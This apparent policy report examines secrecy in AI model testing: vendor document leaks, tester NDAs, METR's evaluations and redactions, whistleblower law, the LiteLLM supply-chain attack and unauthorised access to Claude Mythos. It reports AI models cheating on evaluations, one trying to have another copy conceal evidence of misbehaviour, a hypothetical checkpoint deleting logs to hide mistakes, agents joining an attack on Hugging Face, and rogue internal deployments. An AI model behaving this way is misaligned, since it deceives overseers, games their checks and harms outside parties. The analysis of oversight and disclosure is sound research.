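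Only OpenAI gave a reason on the record for pulling back from Scale. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment* reports that OpenAI also denied the decision had anything to do with Meta seeing its trade secrets. OpenAI's statements were not entirely consistent, since days earlier its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had said that it would keep using Scale and that "we don't want to ice the ecosystem" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI plans to continue working with Scale AI*). Still, Reuters' sources also dated OpenAI's retreat to several months before the Meta deal, so its explanation is probably true at least in part.

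The evidence that customers left to protect their secrets therefore comes from unnamed sources and Scale's competitors. The timing also supports this explanation for Google, which was talking to other vendors within days. But the open documents did not start the departures, because all four customers were already pulling back, or reportedly doing so, before Business Insider published its findings.

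Leaving Scale also protected only future work. Scale's staff still knew what they had learned from earlier projects, and a departing customer had to trust Scale to delete its files. A new vendor would not necessarily keep secrets better. OpenAI had been relying more on Mercor. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters that many AI developers now wanted to hire labellers in-house to keep their data secure. Mercor itself suffered a serious breach in 2026.

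Scale has since turned towards businesses and governments. In July 2026 it named Francis deSouza, formerly chief operating officer of Google Cloud, as chief executive. In *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, Dina (2026) took the choice as a sign of this change. In December Scale cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves AI developers, but said it was still investing in that business. The team's clients included OpenAI and Google, according to *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026), so the break with them may not have been complete.

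### The same mistake at Surge AI

Surge AI, a Scale competitor with $1 billion in revenue in 2024, also left documents open to anyone with the link. One was a Google Doc containing an 83-page set of safety guidelines for the contractors who train chatbots. Surge took it down after a reporter contacted the company, according to Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025).

The guidelines listed which answers contractors should treat as unsafe. A chatbot should refuse to explain "how do I break into an office building?" but could answer "how do people break into office buildings?" in general terms. It should never give medical advice. Claims about AI taking over the world did not count as a safety matter. Surge also told contractors that most of its recent changes allowed chatbots to do more.

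Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research. This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the document, which Surge updated in July 2024, a year before the story, and which gave contractors rules to apply. Surge's clients included Google and OpenAI, and Futurism reported that Surge's contractors also worked on Anthropic's Claude. But Inc. did not link the guidelines to any of these companies, so it is unclear whether Surge exposed a client's policy or only its own.

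Business Insider found another set of files, about Anthropic, in an open Google Drive folder, according to beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. They included a spreadsheet of websites that contractors should use or avoid when working on Claude. The spreadsheet listed more than 120 approved sites and more than 50 banned ones, according to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*. Surge closed the files soon after Business Insider asked about them.

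Anthropic said that it was not involved in making Surge's spreadsheet and had not known the spreadsheet existed. If so, Anthropic could not have protected the file by being careful with its own documents. A developer can mark its documents as confidential and track who receives them, but its vendor will write others, such as summaries, task lists and answers to contractors' questions, that may reveal just as much. A contract would have to cover those explicitly, and someone would have to check that the vendor was complying.

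This leak was also useful to the public. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell University and Morningstar, all on the approved list, told Business Insider they had no agreement letting Anthropic train its models on their material. Anthropic and Surge had no obvious reason to tell them they were on the list. Keeping the spreadsheet secret would have protected Surge's methods, but these organisations would not have known to ask whether anyone was using their work without permission.

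### What this means for testing

There is no report that the open files gave anyone access to a non-public model or its weights, so in this respect the exposure was milder than the Sora leak. Scale's and Surge's contractors were mostly improving models, but developers also have to write instructions for testers, and a leak of those instructions could do more harm.

Instructions reveal a model's known weaknesses. Google's manuals described what Bard did badly because contractors needed to know what to fix. A developer that wants outsiders to attack its safeguards has a similar reason to tell them which attacks have worked so far. A criminal who obtained a list of those attacks could use it until the developer fixed the problems.

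Surge's rules on burglary are a small example of how this might happen. A reader could learn from them that a model may answer a question about what other people do even when it refuses a request for personal instructions. This trick is of little use, since anyone could discover it by talking to a public chatbot, and the permitted answer was only general. The equivalent rule for questions about pathogens, in a model that is not yet public, would be more useful.

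Instructions also reveal the developer's priorities. Anyone who read xAI's files could see that it was paying for 700 prompts to make conversation better. A tester asked to spend two weeks on cyberattacks can guess that the developer expects the new model to be good at them. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset* (Fenkell, 2026), a post explaining why it does not sell to Chinese developers, Scale similarly wrote that the data used to train and test models carries "the priorities of the labs that commissioned it".

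A developer working with a dozen specialists can easily give each a named account and remove it afterwards. The risk of a leak is greater when the developer tests a model through a data vendor, with hundreds of contractors who come and go. The vendor could show each contractor only the instructions for the current task, so that no single link opens the whole manual. But this would make the testing somewhat worse, because contractors who don't know which weaknesses the developer has already found will spend part of their time finding them again.

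## What testers sign

OpenAI's contracts with outside testers give it control over what they publish about models it never releases to the public. The company disclosed part of the wording in November 2025, in an appendix to its post on external testing. Testers would have had trouble publishing it themselves because the contract makes its own terms confidential.

OpenAI described the excerpts as illustrative, and they appear to come from at least two agreements. Two passages call the tester a "Supplier", which suggests paid work. The third calls the tester a "Researcher" and uses different terms for the same ideas, such as "Proprietary Information" instead of "Confidential Information". A tester may therefore have a protection under one agreement but not another, and the passages OpenAI left out could change the meaning of either.

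### The supplier agreement

The supplier agreement makes three kinds of information confidential:

- anything about OpenAI's business, products, technology or research that the tester learns through the work
- the "Supplier Work Product", which presumably means whatever the tester produces, including findings
- the terms of the agreement.

Because work product is on this list, testers must keep their own discoveries secret. If a tester finds that a model lies about its work, the contract treats that finding as OpenAI's confidential information. Keeping the terms secret matters more to readers than to testers, because readers can't tell whether the developer had a veto over a favourable report. Irregular's silence about its clients in 2026 may reflect a similar term.

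The agreement exempts information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that the tester properly received from someone else, so a tester's existing bank of test questions should be exempt. The tester must take all reasonably necessary steps to prevent unauthorised disclosure of everything else. A tester who kept notes behind an open link, as Scale AI did with its clients' instructions, would probably break this promise even if nobody read them.

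Testers have a right to use their findings for research, teaching and academic publication. Depending on the contract, they either keep this right or OpenAI licenses it back to them. The use must be non-commercial, and testers need OpenAI's written permission to disclose confidential information. They must also submit the work for written approval before publishing it.

This right to publish is fairly weak, because the excerpt sets no deadline for OpenAI's answer and does not limit its grounds for refusing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the wording gives it broader power than that. If the company means to check only those two things, it could write that limit into the clause.

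Finally, the agreement treats OpenAI's "Non-Public Models" and their outputs as confidential, along with any work product that comes from using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the tester's proposed publication date. The definition includes "versions and snapshots", so the release of one checkpoint does not free a tester to discuss another.

### The researcher agreement

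The researcher agreement is less restrictive. Confidentiality ends two years after the information is disclosed, except for trade secrets, which must be kept confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. American law treats information as a trade secret if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. OpenAI's training methods would usually qualify. It is less clear whether a model's dangerous behaviour would. OpenAI could argue that rivals would learn from it which training choices to avoid, and a tester could answer that the danger itself has no commercial value.

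It is also unclear when the two years begin for something the tester discovered, since OpenAI never disclosed it to the tester. They might begin when the tester got access to the model or when the tester reported the finding, though on a very strict reading they might never begin.

Researchers can publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version that OpenAI has made generally available. They need written approval to publish results from any other version.

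They may also disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception covers a tester who receives a subpoena, but not one who decides to warn a regulator, unless a law requires the warning. The supplier excerpts contain no such exception, although the full agreement may well have one.

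### A worked example: a dangerous checkpoint

Suppose that three weeks before a launch, a tester finds that a checkpoint deletes log files to hide its mistakes. The tester reports this to OpenAI and also wants to tell the public. The tester's options depend partly on how OpenAI responds.

**If OpenAI releases that checkpoint unchanged**, a researcher can publish, but a supplier apparently still needs written approval because the requirement covers all work product, not only work on non-public models. OpenAI may be less strict in practice. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard NDA, and said it could freely publish the parts of its report that depended only on information that was now public.

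The wording leaves some doubt about what counts as the same version. Testers often use a model without the filters around the public product. If OpenAI releases the same weights behind new filters, it could argue that the public never received the version the tester examined, while the tester could argue that the filters are a separate product. The published passages of the two agreements don't settle this.

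According to OpenAI's answers to the Future of Life Institute, results from the pre-release period need approval, but evaluators who test the released model independently can publish without it. The tester could therefore get around the problem by waiting for the launch, repeating the test and publishing the new result. That would give no one a warning before the launch, and the new result might be less informative. The released model's filters could block the test, and the tester would probably lose access to the raw chain of thought, which might have shown why the model deleted the logs.

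**OpenAI releases a changed version.** This must happen often, since testers commonly receive early checkpoints that developers keep training. The checkpoint in the example stays non-public, so both agreements require approval. The tester can still examine the released version and, if it also deletes logs, publish that finding. But the tester can't reveal without permission that OpenAI knew about the problem before launch.

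If the released version behaves well, the public may never learn that the problem existed. This would be a loss even if OpenAI had fixed it, because a model can stop misbehaving openly without becoming safer. GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and METR wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less of it, since they might have learned to evade detection. Outsiders can compare versions only if someone publishes what the earlier ones did.

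If OpenAI releases nothing, a supplier still needs approval, and the excerpts give no end date for that requirement. A researcher is free to disclose a finding after two years if it is not a trade secret, though it is unclear when the two years start.

Unreleased models can affect people outside the company because developers use them internally. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents running on an internal OpenAI model joined others running on GPT-5.6 Sol in the attack on Hugging Face. A warning about that internal model would have been useful to Hugging Face whether or not OpenAI ever planned to sell the model.

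Versions without safeguards are likely to stay in this category permanently, because developers make them for testing. METR, for example, received a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final checkpoint. The testers with the deepest access therefore need the developer's approval for the longest time.

### Terms in other programmes

Individual experts have sometimes accepted broader secrecy for much less work. In 2023 OpenAI recruited specialists for its Red Teaming Network, a pool of people it could ask to test different models. OpenAI (2023) warned applicants that projects often involved NDAs or might "remain confidential for an indefinite period". OpenAI paid members for their time, which could be as little as five to ten hours a year, and they could still publish their other research. OpenAI also said it had published many of its red-teaming findings.

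In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said that it has the final say over its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models, but that it shows testers any summary of their work before publishing it. In the same survey, Zhipu selected four different arrangements for publishing testers' findings, ranging from publication that doesn't need its approval to company reports with possible redactions. Zhipu would not name its testers, so outsiders can't ask them which arrangement applied to whom.

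Some bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws, are also private. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems in its products but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. It handles some jailbreaks in separate campaigns that researchers must apply to join. Participants in its campaigns on biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 had to sign an NDA. An NDA is easier to justify here than for most findings, because publishing a working jailbreak for biological questions is dangerous. But an NDA that covers everything a participant finds also covers the fact that the safeguards failed, which the public could safely know.

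Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its 2025 report on sabotage risk, the risk that its own models might act in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2026) also saw the unredacted version of the next such report, on Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the redactions in both reports along with the argument, so readers of the public versions could learn from someone outside the company whether the missing passages mattered.

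This check can miss evidence that a developer leaves out of its report. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on whether its models could automate research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section relied substantially on non-public evidence but contained no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. METR did not review whether it was appropriate to leave the evidence out. A developer could avoid having its redactions reviewed by only summarising sensitive evidence from the start, so that the report has no details to redact.

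### The Frontier Risk Report of May 2026

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a different bargain, in which the companies could approve facts but not the report itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The process went as follows:

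1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. It could have details removed or made anonymous.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

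METR concluded that agents in the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not to make them highly robust. The companies could not veto this conclusion, but under the arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion that depended on its non-public information.

Until a company approved the use of its information, it could still leave the pilot silently, for any reason. A company that saw a damning private report could therefore have withdrawn before the public report appeared, and readers would not have known that it had taken part. This makes the companies that stayed a slightly flattering sample.

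METR also used a "redaction summary statement", a sentence at the top of a report stating whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions beyond what the text notes. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that there were no such removals. But METR itself decided what was important, and acknowledged that this was subjective. It let the companies remove "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, without marking each removal.

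The statement is still an improvement on an ordinary NDA, and it takes little effort to add. If a company insists on hiding something that matters, the evaluator can say so without revealing what it is. This would work better if the contract guaranteed the evaluator's right to include the statement.

### Whether approval rights suppress findings

Approval rights let a developer block or soften bad news without anyone outside knowing. The Sora artists complained that OpenAI had to approve their videos, but a safety finding matters to far more people. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR acknowledged that OpenAI could lawfully have vetoed any finding about risk that relied on confidential material, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

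*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) made a related case about models that are already public. It reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. Researchers who feared suspension might study milder problems or share their results only with close contacts. The paper called special access programmes a poor substitute because companies could favour applicants with connections or similar values.

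Their evidence about researchers' fears came from informal discussions among themselves and their colleagues, which they admitted was an imperfect sample. The incentive is still plausible, and it is probably stronger before release, when a tester who loses the developer's goodwill has no other way to access the model.

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they followed set rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Such rules usually require a researcher to report a flaw and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, typically 90 days. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

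The proposal does not cover testing before release, but a developer could easily put the time limit into an NDA. The developer would have three months to fix a dangerous behaviour, after which the tester could describe it. Some findings, such as a method for getting pathogen instructions from a model that people still use, would need to stay confidential for longer. The NDA could allow exceptions for these, provided the developer gave a reason.

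In 2025 Longpre and others followed this with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed standard reports for AI flaws and a shared system for sending them to everyone affected. A flaw in one company's model often exists in another's. Under OpenAI's supplier terms, a tester who found a new jailbreak in an unreleased model would need OpenAI's permission to warn Google that it might also work on Gemini.

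The best argument for NDAs is that developers would not give deep access without them. METR defends them for this reason, and considers it very reasonable for a developer to check a report for sensitive intellectual property. For its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR received raw chains of thought, answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about incidents inside OpenAI. The incidents were important to the assessment and included the model trying to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour, which METR could hardly have learned about through an API.

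This is a good reason for confidentiality, but a weaker one for letting developers approve conclusions. For the Frontier Risk Report, four large companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had in earlier evaluations. Evidently, developers will sometimes share secrets without a veto over the report. The four companies may have agreed to this only because they could leave silently, so it would be useful to see whether they still take part without that option.

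Defenders can also point to critical reports that developers did not stop:

- METR (2026) found that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the claim, because of other evidence that had appeared since.
- METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. The cheating made its main measurement almost useless. The estimated length of task that the model could complete half the time was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. OpenAI approved the report.
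- Wijk and his co-authors reported that about 700 OpenAI agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.
- METR staff found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and METR announced both sets of findings in 2026.

These reports show that developers allowed some embarrassing findings to be published. They are weaker evidence about what happens to a typical tester, because METR or its staff contributed to all of them. METR does not take payment from developers for these assessments, and in August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. A small firm that depends on testing contracts would find it harder to argue with a developer. OpenAI says it offers payment to all its outside assessors and never makes it depend on the results, but a paid tester may still worry about getting the next contract.

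If a developer blocked a report, the report would be confidential, and the fact that the developer blocked it might be too. Counting the critical reports that were published therefore can't establish how many developers blocked.

### What evaluators say review changed

In their own accounts, evaluators mostly describe removing details. After METR's 2025 report on GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR wrote that it had redacted some specifics of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of this affected the conclusions. METR also said it had not changed the conclusions, takeaways or tone of its GPT-5.6 Sol report in response to OpenAI's review.

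Removing details can still make a report harder to check. In its report on another model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a table of assurances from OpenAI that it had assumed were true but had not verified. Most entries were specific, such as a statement that OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. But the entry supporting METR's forecast of future capabilities recorded only that OpenAI had "shared confidential information related to our assumptions". Readers could see that evidence existed but could not judge its quality. Redactions from METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic caused the same problem on a larger scale, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

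The report on the Hugging Face attack changed more. OpenAI had agreed at the outset that Wijk and colleagues could describe the scope and terms of their work. OpenAI made its redactions and commented on the rest of the text. The investigators then made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these edits may have made the report fairer or easier to follow, but a change of emphasis can affect what readers conclude as much as a missing fact can, and readers can't compare the edited report with the earlier draft.

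Evaluators may also soften a report before any company sees it. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR said that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and had a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It attributed these choices partly to its need for good working relationships with the companies.

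The companies had no right to approve that report, so better contract terms would not have prevented this. But they could still have declined to take part in the next one. An evaluator would have less reason to hold back if its access did not depend on the developer's goodwill, for instance if a law guaranteed it.

### What the law limits

The European Union has gone furthest towards such a guarantee. Developers can voluntarily follow its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. For models that pose systemic risks, signatories agree to use independent external evaluators before release, in addition to their own staff. They can skip this if the model is similarly safe to one they have already assessed, or if they look for qualified evaluators and can't find any.

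The code gives evaluators more protection after release. Signatories must then give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, where these exist. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would itself increase the risk.

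This is close to what Longpre and colleagues wanted, with a shorter deadline. It also differs sharply from OpenAI's supplier terms, under which findings from a version without safeguards could stay confidential indefinitely. But the deadline is part of the code's rules on monitoring models already on the market, so a tester who finds something in a checkpoint before launch, as in the worked example, can't safely rely on it.

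Whistleblower laws provide another exception to NDAs, though not necessarily for outsiders. California's SB 53 forbids frontier model developers to use contracts that stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

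That describes an outside tester's work quite well, except for the word "employee". Early drafts of the bill included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final definition does not. Independent contractors are therefore probably unprotected, and so are staff at METR or Apollo Research, because they are not employed by the AI company. Embedded evaluators may have the same problem. An evaluator working inside OpenAI could see the same evidence of danger as a member of its staff, but only the member of staff would clearly have the right to report it.

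The US Defend Trade Secrets Act allows individuals, including contractors and consultants, to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. The Act protects them from liability under trade secret law, but it does not expressly rule out a claim for breach of an NDA. It also does not help when a model is dangerous but the developer has broken no law.

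European whistleblowers have broader protection. The EU's whistleblower directive protects self-employed people and the staff of contractors and suppliers as well as employees, and the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of its own rules. People who follow the directive's procedure are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if they reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. They normally have to report to the company or an authority before going public. A tester in Paris could therefore have a right to report a developer's breach to the authorities, while a tester in San Francisco with the same contract and finding might not.

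## The Mercor breach and unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, 2026

Contracts with testers do little to prevent theft. In March 2026, hackers hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library. The attack hit companies including Mercor, a data vendor to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Two weeks later, a few members of a private group on the chat service Discord began using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and data from the Mercor breach reportedly helped the group find the model.

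### How the attack reached Mercor

Companies build much of their software from libraries, packages of code written by other people. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts a library or tool that many companies trust and waits for them to install it. The attacker doesn't need to find a weakness in any particular victim, or even know who the victims are.

LiteLLM was an attractive target. It gives programs a single way to use more than 100 language models and has nearly 95 million downloads a month, according to TechInformed. A machine that runs it probably holds API keys, because LiteLLM needs them to connect to AI services.

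LiteLLM's chief executive and its technology chief, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explained how they thought the attack had happened:

1. The attackers corrupted Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically but had not fixed which version to use, so it picked up the corrupted one.
2. LiteLLM kept its passwords for publishing new releases in the same environment, where Trivy could read them. The corrupted version gave the attackers those passwords.
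3. On 24 March the attackers published two poisoned versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download libraries.
4. Computers that fetched the newest LiteLLM got a poisoned version, which searched them for passwords, cloud logins and other keys.

The stolen keys went to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's own, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). The attackers had not changed LiteLLM's public source code, so a customer who read it carefully would have found nothing wrong.

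LiteLLM says the poisoned versions were online for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. An alert from NHS Digital gives times almost three hours apart, and LiteLLM warned anyone who had installed the library over a period of more than five hours. In August, *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that the attack might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (OECD, 2026) added a figure of 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs. These figures describe possible exposure, and the number of organisations that lost data is probably much smaller.

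Some users were unaffected because they had pinned LiteLLM, meaning they had set their software to install a particular older version. Mercor presumably had at least one machine that installed the newest version automatically. Mercor may not have chosen to put LiteLLM on that machine, since other libraries install it as a component.

LiteLLM responded by replacing its keys, pausing releases and hiring outside investigators. It began to separate its security scans from the system that publishes releases, so that a corrupted scanner could no longer read the publishing passwords. It also planned to wait before adopting new versions of other people's software. Waiting takes little effort and would have helped LiteLLM's customers too, since a company that waited even a day before installing a new version of LiteLLM would have avoided both malicious ones.

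### What Mercor confirmed and what Lapsus$ claimed

Mercor told Nolan (2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, that it had moved promptly to contain the problem, and that outside experts were investigating. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks security threats, Mercor was the first organisation to acknowledge officially that the campaign had hit it. Mercor did not say what the intruders had taken.

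Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including 939 gigabytes of source code. Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, described the claim as hundreds of gigabytes, so it is unclear even how much Lapsus$ claimed to have. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal support tickets and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. It also published two videos that supposedly showed contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

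If the samples are genuine, they show that Lapsus$ had some of Mercor's data, but not that it had four terabytes. An extortion gang has a reason to exaggerate, because a victim will pay more if it thinks the gang has everything. Mercor did not answer questions about the claims, but its silence isn't evidence either way.

It is also unclear who broke into Mercor. Security researchers attribute the poisoning of LiteLLM to TeamPCP, which specialises in supply-chain attacks, whereas Lapsus$ usually tricks employees into giving up their logins. Researchers at the security firm Wiz thought the two groups had recently begun to collaborate, and TeamPCP had reportedly announced that it wanted partners to extort its victims. TeamPCP may therefore have passed Mercor's stolen keys to Lapsus$. Lapsus$ could also have broken in separately, but that would be quite a coincidence, and Mercor itself linked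 the incident to LiteLLM.

Mercor's clients were worried mainly about their training methods. WIRED reported that hackers may have obtained details of how leading developers build their models, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). TechInformed found that Mercor's help pages mention Slack, Airtable and Notion as shared workspaces for its projects. A thief who copied these workspaces could have read the instructions to contractors and the discussions about them. Scale AI's open documents had exposed similar instructions a year earlier, but the evidence in that case showed only that outsiders could read them, whereas a criminal gang said it had copied Mercor's data.

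There is no public report that the thieves obtained a model or its weights from Mercor. But Mercor also evaluates models for developers, so they may have found material about testing. If they took unpublished test questions, the client who paid for the questions might not know to replace them.

### Clients, contractors and investors

Meta paused its work with Mercor, according to a WIRED report cited in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Benzinga reported that the pause was indefinite and that other developers were reconsidering their relationships with Mercor. A Meta spokesman later confirmed the pause to The Wall Street Journal and said Meta was investigating. In July, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported that Mercor had lost its work for Meta because of the breach. There is no public sign that Meta has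 returned. Meta could leave more easily than most clients because it has a stake in Scale AI.

OpenAI did not stop its projects. It told WIRED that the breach did not affect its users' data, and that it was checking whether its own proprietary data was affected. The claim about user data is plausible, because a data vendor has little reason to hold ordinary users' conversations. Whether proprietary data was affected mattered more, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was also investigating, but Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal. In July Dina still listed OpenAI and Anthropic as Mercor's customers, along with Google.

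Several of Mercor's contractors filed class actions in California on 1 April, according to HR Dive, and one of the suits concerned more than 40,000 people. By 22 April there were at least seven suits, according to a Journal story excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The plaintiffs alleged that the breach had exposed recorded job interviews, screenshots of workers' computers and facial biometric data, which people can't change as they would a stolen password.

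The screenshots may be a problem for clients as well. According to one of the complaints, Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Such monitoring can discourage contractors from leaking or cheating. But a screenshot of confidential work is also a copy of part of the project, so closer monitoring leaves more secrets in one place for a thief to find. A vendor could reduce this risk by deleting the images after a few days.

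Another suit, filed in Texas, also names Berrie AI, the company behind LiteLLM, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. A third defendant is Delve Technologies, which had certified that Berrie complied with certain industry standards. An anonymous post had accused Delve of arranging sham audits, which Delve denied, according to a Business Insider story reposted on Corrmag. Even an honest audit might not have helped Mercor, since Scale had cited several security standards shortly before reporters found its open files.

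Mercor said it strongly disputed the "speculative claims" in the lawsuits. It may also try to move the lawsuits to arbitration, which its agreement with contractors requires, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm that was looking for clients to bring such claims. Arbitration is private, so the public would probably learn less about the breach than from a trial. No ruling or settlement was publicly known by early December 2026.

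In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value before the breach, according to *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Losing Meta must have hurt, but a vendor that doubles in value within months of a serious breach has only a modest financial reason to spend more on security. Foody also described how Mercor was extending its work from AI developers to other large companies, using the same network of experts and technical infrastructure for both. This is efficient, but it might let a future thief reach more clients' secrets with a single login.

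### The second attack on LiteLLM

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October 2026, seven months after the first attack. In May somebody at the company had accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool. According to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026), LiteLLM noticed and removed the file but did not cancel the key, so it still worked in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by LiteLLM engineer Mateo Wang (2026), explains that the key led to the theft of three access tokens for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code, and then to another poisoned release.

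The poisoned version was on PyPI for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was checking which AI models they could reach with stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service. There is no report that this attack affected Mercor or any outside tester, but it shows that thieves already check whether the keys they steal give access to AI models. If a tester kept a key to a non-public model on an infected machine, the thief might find that model in the same way, even without planning to attack an AI developer.

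### How the Discord group reached Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Because the model was so good at hacking, Anthropic offered it only to selected partners, who would use it to find and fix software flaws. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included more than 40 technology companies and other institutions, according to Tech Brew (2026). Anthropic hoped to release models of this class to the public eventually, but not this preview.

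Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and had used it regularly since. Their channel was for finding information about unreleased AI models, and they had tried several ways to get access before one worked. According to Tech Brew's headline, they had Mythos before CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency.

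According to press accounts, the group relied on a member with legitimate access to some of Anthropic's systems and on a guess about where the model was online. Fortune (2026) called the member a third-party contractor for Anthropic, while VKTR called them a current employee of one of Anthropic's contractors. Bloomberg described the guess as an educated one, and Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) reports that it drew on the group's familiarity with how Anthropic had formatted the addresses of other models.

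It is unclear whether the contractor's job was to evaluate models, since the description could also fit someone who labelled data or maintained software. This affects the incident's relevance to testers in particular, but a developer would have much the same problem either way, because the contractor had a genuine account and apparently used it for something Anthropic had not approved.

The connection to Mercor rests on weaker evidence. According to Claw Times, Fortune reported that the group had used naming conventions from the Mercor breach to make its guess. This is plausible, since a data vendor's files could easily contain the internal names or addresses of the models its contractors work with. If it is true, somebody used Mercor's data within two weeks of the LiteLLM attack. It would also mean that the breach harmed a client through naming conventions, which a security team assessing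 the damage would probably have considered far less important than training methods.

The Mercor data may not have been essential. Developers have to publish the names of released models so that customers can use them, and hobbyists who track new models might have worked out the naming pattern anyway. The reports also don't establish that Mercor was the contractor whose access the group used. Anthropic referred only to "one of our third-party vendor environments" and does not appear to have named the vendor since.

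### Anthropic's response and what the group did

Bloomberg had good evidence that the group was using the model. According to Gizmodo's *Some Unknown Group Is Reportedly Using Claude Mythos Without Permission*, a member gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. A live demonstration is harder to fake than screenshots, though an impostor could still have passed off another model as Mythos. The evidence about when the access began and how many people had it is weaker, because it came from an anonymous source familiar with the group.

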